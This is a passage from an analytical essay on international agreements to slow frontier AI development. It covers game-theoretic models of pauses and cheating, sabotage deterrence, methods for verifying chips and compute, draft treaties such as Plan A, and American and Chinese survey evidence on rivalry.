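which gives a *p* of about 32%. Such a low figure is enough because a cheat has 1.5 to lose and only 0.7 to gain.

The time available for detection depends on how quickly the follower could catch up. In Gan's model, the follower advances by doing its own research and absorbing methods that spread from the leader. Absorption accounts for 81% of its initial progress but slows as the gap closes, because fewer methods are left to absorb. A follower that began six months behind would therefore need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

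During the pause, neither country improves its models, but both keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins later has more chips, so it takes less time to reach the leader's frozen position. This leaves less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. To keep a 32% chance of timely detection, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. The agreement remains worthwhile only while monitoring costs each country less than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race.

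| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain falls to zero at month 18.9, when the response window has fallen to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for inspections.

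If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last at least until month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because a country that cheated later could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause was due to end. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement could begin. Cooperation would last only until month 10.9 if a government needed two months to restart its programme after a warning, or if compute doubled every three months. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and verified it, they could continue until month 25.5, because the pause would be worth more to them.

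At the 32% detection threshold, a secret breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. That threshold deters cheating in the model because a cheat would expect to do no better by gambling than by complying, but a government might not accept those odds when its survival is at stake. Achieving even a 50% chance of timely detection would reduce each country's payoff by 1.56 at the start of the pause, which is more than the agreement is worth. Gan's deal can therefore make cheating unattractive without giving either side confidence that it would catch a cheat, which a verifiable limit requires.

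Gan counts the cost of monitoring in resources and leaves out the transparency-security trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman see as the main obstacle to arms control. If exposing secrets to inspectors harmed each country as much as paying for the inspections, the effect would be the same as doubling the cost of monitoring, and no agreement could begin.

The model also omits the civilian benefits of developing AI. If advancing brought a country an extra 0.25, a tenth of what mutual restraint is worth, the gain from cooperation would fall from 1.5 to 1.25 and cheating would become more tempting. The agreement would then need a response window of 12.2 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day.

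Cooperation is harder to sustain in Gan's model when a race is either very dangerous or not dangerous enough. His payoffs put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40%, but the scenario behind the model implies 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so the follower would have no reason to fear detection. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement could last from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe were only 28%, the leader would be willing to race in response to cheating from the start, but avoiding a race would be worth so little that cooperation would end almost at once.

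### Why near-equal rivals have less time

A gap between the two countries gives the leader time, because a follower that cheats must close it before getting ahead. Suppose the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind. It relies on its own research, which does not slow down as it catches up, and reaches the leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan finds that no agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost.

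If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the one that cheats ahead. Whether they can cooperate then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first six months, an agreement is never possible at the original cost. If it equals the first 12 months' progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

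This seems to contradict the history of nuclear arms control, in which the Soviet Union accepted limits on missiles after reaching rough parity. But parity mattered there because it made the terms acceptable to the side that had been behind. Gan mostly avoids the question of terms by assuming the follower would get half the control in a race despite being behind. When he gives the leader 55% instead, the follower has less to gain from restraint and cooperation ends at month 10.8, or at month 2.9 if the leader gets 60%.

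Parity can therefore help two countries agree while leaving them less time to catch a breach. The second effect was weak for nuclear weapons, because a few hidden missiles would have changed little between countries that each had more than a thousand. A small secret lead in AI could matter much more if it helped a country develop the next system faster, but it is uncertain whether it would. In Gan's simulation, a follower that secretly overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. Gan treats the breakout as decisive in his game anyway, because he assumes that a country could exploit a temporary lead.

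Roussel and colleagues' model also gives mixed results. They write that Preemption dominates when the two states are nearly level, but under their formulas a mutual pause becomes possible at a lower *C* at exact parity than when one state has a modest lead. At parity, however, the states have to trust each other over a much wider range.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

A treaty may be unnecessary if each country can wreck the other's most dangerous projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state would see a rival's attempt at superintelligence as a threat to its own survival, whether the project succeeded or escaped control. The state would therefore sabotage the project before completion, and a rival that expected this would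 not attempt it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalating actions. A state would begin with espionage and then secretly damage a training run, for instance by having a blackmailed insider tamper with the training data. It could move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally to missiles. Data centres are hard to protect from such attacks. They estimate that building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still reach them.

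Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because these means of attack already exist and states can use them without long negotiations. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. If they are right, two states could restrain each other even if their interests were almost completely opposed. Sabotage also avoids one of Gan's difficulties, because a country that has fallen behind might still be able to disable a data centre even if it could not win a race it restarted.

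According to Gan, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race to AGI, point out that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. Developers might learn to spread training over many sites, or to make large advances with fewer chips, which would leave a rival with no obvious target. A state might also use AI to improve its defences. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the ABM Treaty. Their alternative to a treaty would then depend partly on one, and the ABM Treaty lasted only until the United States wanted the defences it banned.

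MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, against a project whose purpose and progress are uncertain. A state could strike too early and start a war over a commercial data centre, or strike too late. It would also have to convince its rival that it was willing to attack a nuclear power. Secret sabotage carries less risk of escalation, partly because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. But sabotage won't deter a government that blames a software fault for its failed run. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, which is hard to combine with sabotage that is meant to go unnoticed.

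"Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), recognises the danger of mistakes. It recommends that states agree on the steps of the escalation ladder, build large data centres away from cities and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. It also suggests that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complies. MAIM therefore still needs much of the information that a treaty would require. The threat of attack might persuade a reluctant government to provide this information, but it also makes knowledge of a data centre's location and weaknesses more valuable to an enemy.

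### What the models need from governments

The models are most useful for finding the conditions that restraint depends on. Fudenberg and Koh's results on delays and Gan's on the response window show that seeing a breach late can ruin an agreement that both sides want. Tan's results on prize-sharing and Roussel and colleagues' on the winner's advantage suggest that a state will take fewer risks if losing the race is bearable. Negotiators can influence these conditions, for example by shortening the time between a warning and a response or by guaranteeing the loser access to the winner's technology.

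Modelers have to assume the payoffs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and that his dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Small changes in such values can reverse the result, as the example with civilian benefits shows. The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, but Roussel and colleagues note that an American government facing an election every four years may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest.

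Knowing the exact payoffs would not always be enough to predict the outcome. In Gan's game, both countries can still race even when monitoring is good enough to support cooperation, because neither gains by stopping alone. The same is true in the Trust world and in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Whether two governments reach the better outcome depends on what each expects the other to do, and each may have reasons to misstate its intentions. For example, a leader who would rather wait than race after discovering a breach has a strong reason to hide that preference, because the agreement depends on the rival believing that the leader would race.

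## Whether limits on AI development can be checked

In Gan's model, a pause needs a 32% chance of timely detection, while two moderately rivalrous states in the earlier prisoner's dilemma need about 70%. Whether inspectors could detect AI violations that reliably is partly an engineering question. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that they could, because military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart.

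Most proposals for verifying AI agreements avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on what a system is for. Inspectors would count AI chips and check the size and kind of each large training run, regardless of who ordered it.

Compute is easier to verify than the other ingredients of AI. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, points out that inspectors can measure compute and that only a few companies have much of it. It is also much harder to smuggle 10,000 chips out of a building than an algorithm, which a researcher can memorise.

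The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a standard unit, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A run of 10²⁴ operations therefore takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish it in a month, while 16 chips would take five years.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what its owner claims, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which excludes most universities and small companies.

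### Finding the chips

An agreement would probably begin with each state declaring its data centres and the chips in them. Governments could exchange these lists immediately. A rival would learn little about a country's research from its list, but would learn how much compute the country has and where to aim an attack. Nobody could detect cheating from a list without comparing it with other evidence.

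Sales records are one source of such evidence, since few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. These may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread a single training run across many smaller sites.

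Intelligence agencies can look for whatever the declarations omit. They can already do this without the other side's consent. Satellites can photograph large buildings and their power supplies, while spies, intercepted messages and hacking may reveal what happens inside. But a spy may also learn much that has nothing to do with compliance, and a government that accuses its rival may be unable to show other countries the evidence without exposing its source.

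Smuggling shows how hard it is to count a rival's chips from outside. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents in one place could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

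But the smugglers were hiding these chips from Washington, and Beijing had no duty to report them. Under an agreement, China would have to declare them, and its police could help find them. The wide range in Epoch AI's estimate reflects how much Americans know without Chinese help. It also means that American inspectors would start without a reliable total to check China's declaration against.

Physical inspections could reduce the uncertainty. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They could start immediately because the work needs no new technology. They would not need to see any code, but they would learn about a site's layout, equipment and security.

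Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show the maximum distance between the chip and that server. A reply within 10 milliseconds, for example, would put the chip within 1,500 kilometres. This method reveals only a rough position and requires no site visits. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could fake the chip's location. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips will probably need better protection before governments can rely on this method.

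### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know that nobody is using them for a forbidden run. One method is compute accounting, in which the owner shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for such a run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If a forbidden run takes about 700,000, the owner has to account for more than 90% of the chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, the owner has to account for more than 99%. Verification therefore has to become more accurate as data centres grow.

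The owner of a data centre would keep a log of every computing job, and inspectors would rerun parts of a sample to see whether the results matched. Power meters and other sensors could show whether the logged jobs accounted for all of the site's activity. Network taps could record the data passing between chips and reveal undeclared work. Engineers could add some versions of these devices to existing data centres, but they still have to build and test much of the equipment. A state might also find ways to disguise its work.

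Rerunning a job also exposes the code and data behind it. The rerun would therefore have to happen in a data centre so secure that neither side could steal from it, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Cryptography may eventually let an owner prove what a program did without revealing the program. At present, such a proof can take about a million times as long as the original computation, so inspectors could demand proofs for only a tiny sample of computations.

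A cruder approach is to make the chips less useful for training. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer written questions send out very little. Inspectors could put 128 chips in a group with fast internal connections and a very slow connection to everything else. If the slow connection carried 10 megabytes per second, it would take more than a day to send one full set of updates to a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Ordinary training needs such exchanges many times an hour.

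*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this method as especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and inspectors never see the code. A slow connection would hamper some legitimate services, such as video generation. It would also limit training less effectively if developers learned to train large models with less communication.

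The most ambitious tools are built into the hardware. Many chips already have features that control which software they run, and improved versions could keep a trustworthy record of what the chips do. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would add a secure processor beside the AI chip. This processor could check whether the chip's memory matches its declared task, or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. A protective casing could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it.

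Such a device could report compliance and little else, which would greatly ease the trade-off between transparency and security. But if it failed, it could expose the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Each government would also suspect the other of building a back door into the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the governments could design it together and justify every choice. Or each could make its own processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors produced different results. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suppose the duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%, which they think chip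 owners could accept.

Inspectors would also have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart about one device in 1,000. This would give a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if a factory had altered 1,000, more than 99% if it had altered 5,000, and only 0.1% if it had altered one. Sampling therefore works fairly well against illegal training, which needs thousands of compromised chips, but offers almost no protection against the theft of a finished model, which may need only one.

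### Learning from the people involved

A secret project needs engineers, managers and guards, and any of them might report it. Whistleblower programmes could reward and protect those who do, and inspectors could interview staff. Both methods have precedents and need little new technology. A programme limited to questions about breaches also would not need to collect trade secrets.

The effectiveness of whistleblowing is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. If 500 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 39%. A government can make each person less likely to report by choosing loyal staff and threatening them, so whistleblowing is likely to work less well in the states that inspectors most need to watch.

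*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining six kinds of evidence: security features on chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. It treats them as largely independent and argues that each could eventually verify compliance on its own. Even if each method had only a 40% chance of catching a breach, three independent methods would together have a 78% chance, which is enough for the moderate rivals in the prisoner's dilemma. But a state planning to cheat would prepare for all of them at once. Strict secrecy at a single site could defeat whistleblowers, interviewers and spies together, which would lower the combined chance.

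### A treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, turns these tools into a draft agreement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that eventually included nearly every country, and they would set these limits on new training runs:

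| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

People could keep using existing models, but the ceiling on training is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the ceiling would allow. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the ceiling.

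Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. They would check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones, and whether permitted training used only approved methods. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips, and a state could demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

An earlier version, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets terms for such visits. Under its *Article X*, other parties could inspect sites in a country up to 20 times a year, and a majority of the governing council could change that number. The inspected state and the state that requested the visit would both have to approve the inspectors. Officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Inspectors would report only information relevant to the treaty.

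Twenty visits would cover very little of a large country, so their value would depend on good intelligence about where to go. The right to approve inspectors protects secrets, but a state could use it to delay a visit. The annotations to the earlier draft describe many of its numbers as guesses that need further study. The November version relies less on a central agency and more on checks by the United States and China. This suits two governments that would trust their own intelligence services more than an international body.

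The ceiling would also constrain capabilities less over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year to a third of its previous level. The table below shows what would happen if that trend continued after the agreement began.

| Years since the agreement began | Operations for a capability that first needed 10²⁴ | Time on 16 H100s |
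|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1 week |

After a little more than four years, developers could reach the prohibited capability with runs that needed no approval. Progress can also be sudden. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven.

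The draft would therefore ban research on better training methods as well. In Article VIII of the earlier version, the ban covered more efficient ways to build frontier models, methods for training on scattered or consumer hardware, and advances in making AI chips. To enforce it, governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Article IX would also have placed auditors permanently inside some organisations. The November draft argues that enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

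The ban on new training methods is the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method may leave no trace until somebody uses it. The ban therefore has to rely on informants and interviews, and nobody can estimate well how effective they would be. Yet a halt that might last for decades needs the ban, because without it the limit on chips would lose most of its effect within five years.

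The draft acknowledges that the United States would also surrender its lead in AI, everyone would lose some benefits, and inspections might leak sensitive information. It argues that the danger of superintelligence justifies accepting these drawbacks. A government that put the chance of extinction near 10%, as the draft says many experts do, might agree, but the draft accepts that neither Washington nor Beijing was concerned enough in mid-2025.

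### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a less restrictive agreement called Plan A. It is written as a fictional history in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, where each country can audit the other. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, says they could find 98.5% of existing chips by checking customer records and spotting large data centres. It says the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare.

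Development then continues under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. Ordinary data centres may run only approved models. Companies develop new models at separate research sites, where American and Chinese auditors, with the help of monitoring devices, make sure that the companies record everything they do. This simplifies the checks, because inspectors at most sites need only confirm that no training is taking place.

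Under the plan's preferred option, companies at the research sites would keep few trade secrets, because they would have to publish almost all their code and methods. The models' parameters would stay secret, partly because outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a thief who could use the whole connection would need about 12 days to steal a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. *Introducing Plan A* says the theft would take decades, which would be true only of an enormous model. The plan's stronger protection is to put everything sent out into a public record, where others could look for signs of theft.

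*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares this with two more secretive options. In both, auditors and researchers work inside a secure site, but they release redacted reports in the first and almost nothing in the second. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of Plan A, gives further estimates.

| Rule for research sites | New methods that leak | All progress available to a secret project | Safety-relevant information available to outsiders |
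|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Release redacted reports | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Keep people and findings inside | 14% | 7% | 0% |

The second column of figures is based on the assumption that half of AI progress comes from methods and data and half from training compute. If companies publish their research, 67% of the first half and 10% of the second reach secret projects, or about 38% of progress overall. These are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. They still quantify a version of the transparency-security trade-off that the earlier arms control cases lacked, in which openness helps outsiders judge whether a system is safe but also helps a cheat build one.

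The AI Futures Project accepts this leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. A government that cares about relative gains may disagree, because publication would end the leading country's advantage in methods by sharing them with the follower. The plan might therefore suit China, but it would be harder to persuade Washington to accept it.

Plan A also allows much more hidden compute than the November draft does. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the project would have about a million, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than an hour. The November draft warns that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips,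 not their share of the total.

The AI Futures Project replies that the secret project would still be much smaller than the legal ones. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the secret project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive AI system. Gan assumes a much faster breakout in estimating that such a pause could last about 19 months. Which view is closer to the truth depends partly on how much future progress will need huge amounts of compute and how much will come from methods that a secret project could copy.

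In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that publishing research would speed up the discovery of an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict the exchange of ideas and have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. One reply was that the project's plan does try to slow new methods and gets most of its progress from added compute. Another was that under the critic's scheme both governments would learn of the dangerous algorithm, and each could then use it in secret. Counting chips would then not help, and restraint would depend on both governments fearing the result.

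### When a state leaves openly

Inspectors look for secret breaches, but a government may also withdraw openly. Aarne and Petrie argue that this may make an agreement unstable if it relies on verification alone, with chips proving what work they have done and governments deciding how to respond. A state that withdrew would keep all its chips and could start a forbidden run that day. Its rival would know at once but might need weeks to decide on a response and restart its own programme.

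In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side's payoff is 3 from mutual restraint and 1 from a mutual race, while a successful solo race gives the racer 4. Let *h* be the chance that a head start proves decisive. A state that openly leaves the agreement can expect 4*h* + 1 × (1 − *h*), which is more than it gets from mutual restraint when *h* is above 67%. If the state counts each point its rival gains as a loss of half a point, leaving is the better choice when *h* is above 29%. Better inspections would not change either threshold, because a state that leaves openly is already certain to be detected.

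The proposed alternative is a ruleset-based agreement, in which the chips block forbidden computations. A state that withdrew would first have to defeat the protection on thousands of chips or make new chips, which would give its rival time to respond. Changes to the rules would need the approval of the main parties and would expire after a set period. If the parties could not agree on an extension, a basic set of rules would remain in force.

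This lowers *h* but requires far more trust in the hardware. A flaw in a monitoring device might let a rival read secrets, while a flaw in a device that enforces rules might let the rival shut down a country's data centres during a crisis. A government might also fear that its rival would block reasonable changes to the rules. Each side gains protection from the other's sudden withdrawal but gives up some control over machines its economy may depend on.

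Plan A addresses the same danger by having each country build its new data centres near its rival. The United States would build in Mongolia, near China, and China would build in Canada. Neither could defend its sites against the other, so each would destroy its own if the deal collapsed. Both sides would then go back to a smaller agreed stock of chips that reflected the balance before the deal. A government that withdrew would therefore lose most of the compute it had hoped to use.

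*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of the deal breaking down or badly degrading within ten years at about 50%, compared with about 20% for a secret project overtaking it or being about to. If those estimates are roughly right, negotiators should care at least as much about making any collapse orderly as about finding hidden chips. But the remedy requires both governments to place some of their most valuable assets within easy reach of a rival, and to believe that the owner would really destroy them. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing unless it was already badly frightened of a race.

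### An AI cartel

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has published a proposal for an "AI cartel". In a cartel, the main producers jointly restrict supply and share the benefit. The comparison fits frontier AI in one respect, since a few countries control the best chips and models. It also suggests a motive for cooperation other than fear of superintelligence, because the United States and China might both gain by keeping other countries from catching up.

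Whether a cartel would need the verification tools depends on whom it restrains. If its members only denied advanced chips to others, they could watch exports without opening their own laboratories to inspectors. That would resemble the NPT, which restricted other countries much more than it did the superpowers, and it would leave the United States and China free to race. If the members also limited their own training, each would be tempted to exceed its quota, as oil producers often do, and they would need the same inspections as under any other agreement. Countries outside the cartel would have good reason to build their own chips.

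### What a chip count misses

NIPP (2026), the institute that sees opposed political goals as the main cause of arms races, makes the more basic objection that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a category error. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the rivalry is over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. It adds that China is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, and that a general slowdown would therefore help China.

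Inspectors can count compute, one of the inputs to AI development, but the count doesn't measure the danger governments fear. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment to learn how close it is to bomb material. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, however, might produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on its data and methods. Developers can also improve a model after its main training or by giving it more computing time to answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that proving compliance with a technical rule does not prove that the rule reduces the danger.

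Inspectors could test the models directly, and secure hardware might let them do so without seeing the parameters. But researchers do not yet know how to test reliably for many dangerous abilities. A compute ceiling therefore has to be low enough to stop models that might be dangerous, so it also stops many that are not.

Military secrets are a harder problem than commercial ones because a government can't publish them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, finds that states could verify many AI agreements even under pessimistic assumptions, but that AI in mobile military systems would be much harder to check. Limits on frontier training don't apply to drones or vehicles, but they must cover large data centres that serve the armed forces. Exempting those sites would make them the obvious place to cheat, while inspecting them may reveal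 what else the armed forces do there.

Sensors that report only a site's total activity could reduce what monitoring exposes, as could the kind of managed access that chemical weapons inspectors use. Neither would hide how much computing power the armed forces have, or where it is. That may be acceptable to two governments that already watch each other's largest data centres by satellite, but a smaller or more secretive programme would have more to lose.

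Some opponents of Plan A also fear domestic surveillance, and several have called its tracking of chips "Orwellian", according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a reply to them. The plan tracks specialised chips in data centres, not people's own computers. But if more efficient methods made consumer hardware dangerous, governments would have to monitor far more hardware or give up the limit.

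### Untested between rivals

No two rival states have ever run a system for checking limits on AI development, and most of the technical parts are still being developed. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by a researcher in the field, says interest is growing but the work is far from adequate. The American think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

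Early trials have been small. The hardware company Amodo has worked on a pilot system for a single rack of chips. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it argues that such tools would let the United States and China slow down without trusting each other. One proposed check is to erase a rack's memory regularly so that nobody can build up a forbidden model there. In an initial test, Amodo took about 24 hours to erase one rack and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Engineers may solve these problems fairly quickly, but a national system would have to cover many thousands of racks while their owners were using them.

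Feasibility studies can test whether a device works in a laboratory and whether friendly experts can defeat it, but not how well it would resist an intelligence service that had years to prepare, controlled the building and could pressure the staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also assumes strong political support for cooperation, so it can estimate what willing governments could build, but not whether rivals would grant the access the system depends on.

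The studies also do not establish how often inspectors would wrongly suspect honest states. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centres every month and 1% of checks wrongly suggested a breach, they would raise 120 false alarms a year. Coe and Vaynman's model excludes false alarms. In practice, broken sensors and badly kept logs would look much like cheating, and a government that restarted its programme after a false alarm would destroy the agreement. Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more real breaches and take longer to confirm the rest.

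## What surveys, experiments and war games show about rivalry

How a government interprets a false alarm depends partly on what it already thinks of its rival. Survey experiments, polls and war games offer some evidence of how people judge a rivalry and whether new information changes their minds.

### Whether people mind a rival's gain

The theory of relative gains is about states, but researchers can test a version of it on individuals. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, described a trade policy to 2,350 Americans from a nationally representative panel. One group read that both the United States and its trading partner would gain jobs. A second group read that the United States would gain jobs and the partner would lose them, and a third read the reverse.

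Support was 69% higher when the United States gained. The partner's outcome made no difference on average. The two policies that helped Americans scored 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the earlier worked example, this would mean a weight *w* of about zero on the rival's payoff.

But the average combines two groups with opposite preferences. People who scored above the median on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone values hierarchy between groups, liked the policy more when the partner lost. Those below the median preferred that both countries gain. The half of the sample who saw trade as helping one country at another's expense also preferred the partner to lose. Mutz and Kim had recorded these attitudes at least two months earlier, so the experiment did not create them. But Mutz and Kim could not randomly assign people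 a zero-sum outlook, so something else about these people may explain their answers.

Respondents also thought the United States gained more when its partner lost, although the number of American jobs was the same. A negotiator who offers a rival some benefit may therefore make the deal look worse at home, even if their own country loses nothing.

Some respondents may have wanted to come out ahead but disliked putting foreigners out of work. A later experiment separated these motives by surveying 1,733 Americans online in August 2018, during the trade war with China. Some were asked about lifting import limits, which would benefit both countries. Support was 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale among those who read that the Chinese would gain much more than Americans. The drop was only 0.29 points when the partner was an unnamed country. Others were asked about new import limits that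 would help Americans and hurt the Chinese. Support was 0.57 points lower among those who read that the Chinese would lose much more than Americans gained. Americans apparently disliked China gaining more than the United States, but many did not want to harm it. A uniform ceiling on AI training resembles the first case, since it might make both countries safer but benefit China more, as the follower.

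Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger ran parallel experiments in both countries between December 2020 and January 2021 for *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (2022). Respondents read that their country was rising or declining relative to a partner, then considered a trade agreement with that partner.

| What respondents read | Change in support for the agreement |
|---|---|
| Americans: the US is declining relative to an unnamed country | −43% |
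| Americans: the US is declining relative to China | −86% |
| Chinese: China is declining relative to an unnamed country | −18% |
| Chinese: China is rising relative to the US | −28% |

Relative gains do not easily explain the last result, because those respondents had read that their own country was getting ahead. Naming the United States was enough to put them off. Some of this hostility may be a reaction to American policy. *Public Responses To Foreign Protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan 2022) found that learning of American protectionism reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade and cooperation on technology, partly because they wanted to retaliate. American export controls on chips could have a similar effect on support for an AI agreement, though the experiments did not test that.

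These experiments all concern economic cooperation, where theorists expect relative gains to matter less than in security. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a more direct test, a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Respondents read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. They then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and whether it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. The answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many people did not see the two policies as alternatives.

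Before answering, some respondents read a short news article. One article urged the United States to stay ahead, and two warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The warning that quoted Elon Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The other, which quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, had no clear effect. No article changed support for cooperation much. A warning can therefore reduce support for racing without increasing support for cooperation, and even that effect may depend on who gives the warning.

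Americans have long supported limiting nuclear weapons by agreement, though this broad support did not save New START. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found in a working paper that 84% to 88% supported arms control talks with Russia and China, though few knew much about existing treaties. In a YouGov poll that NTI commissioned with ReThink Media, 91% supported capping American and Russian arsenals, including 89% of Trump voters.

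### What Americans say about slowing AI

American polls on AI give very different impressions of how much people care about beating China, in large part because they ask different questions. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) is based on a survey of 3,488 adults. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a poll of 1,001 registered voters, and Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports one of 2,702. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, commissioned its own survey. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more recent, and El Balad's report on it gives detailed figures.

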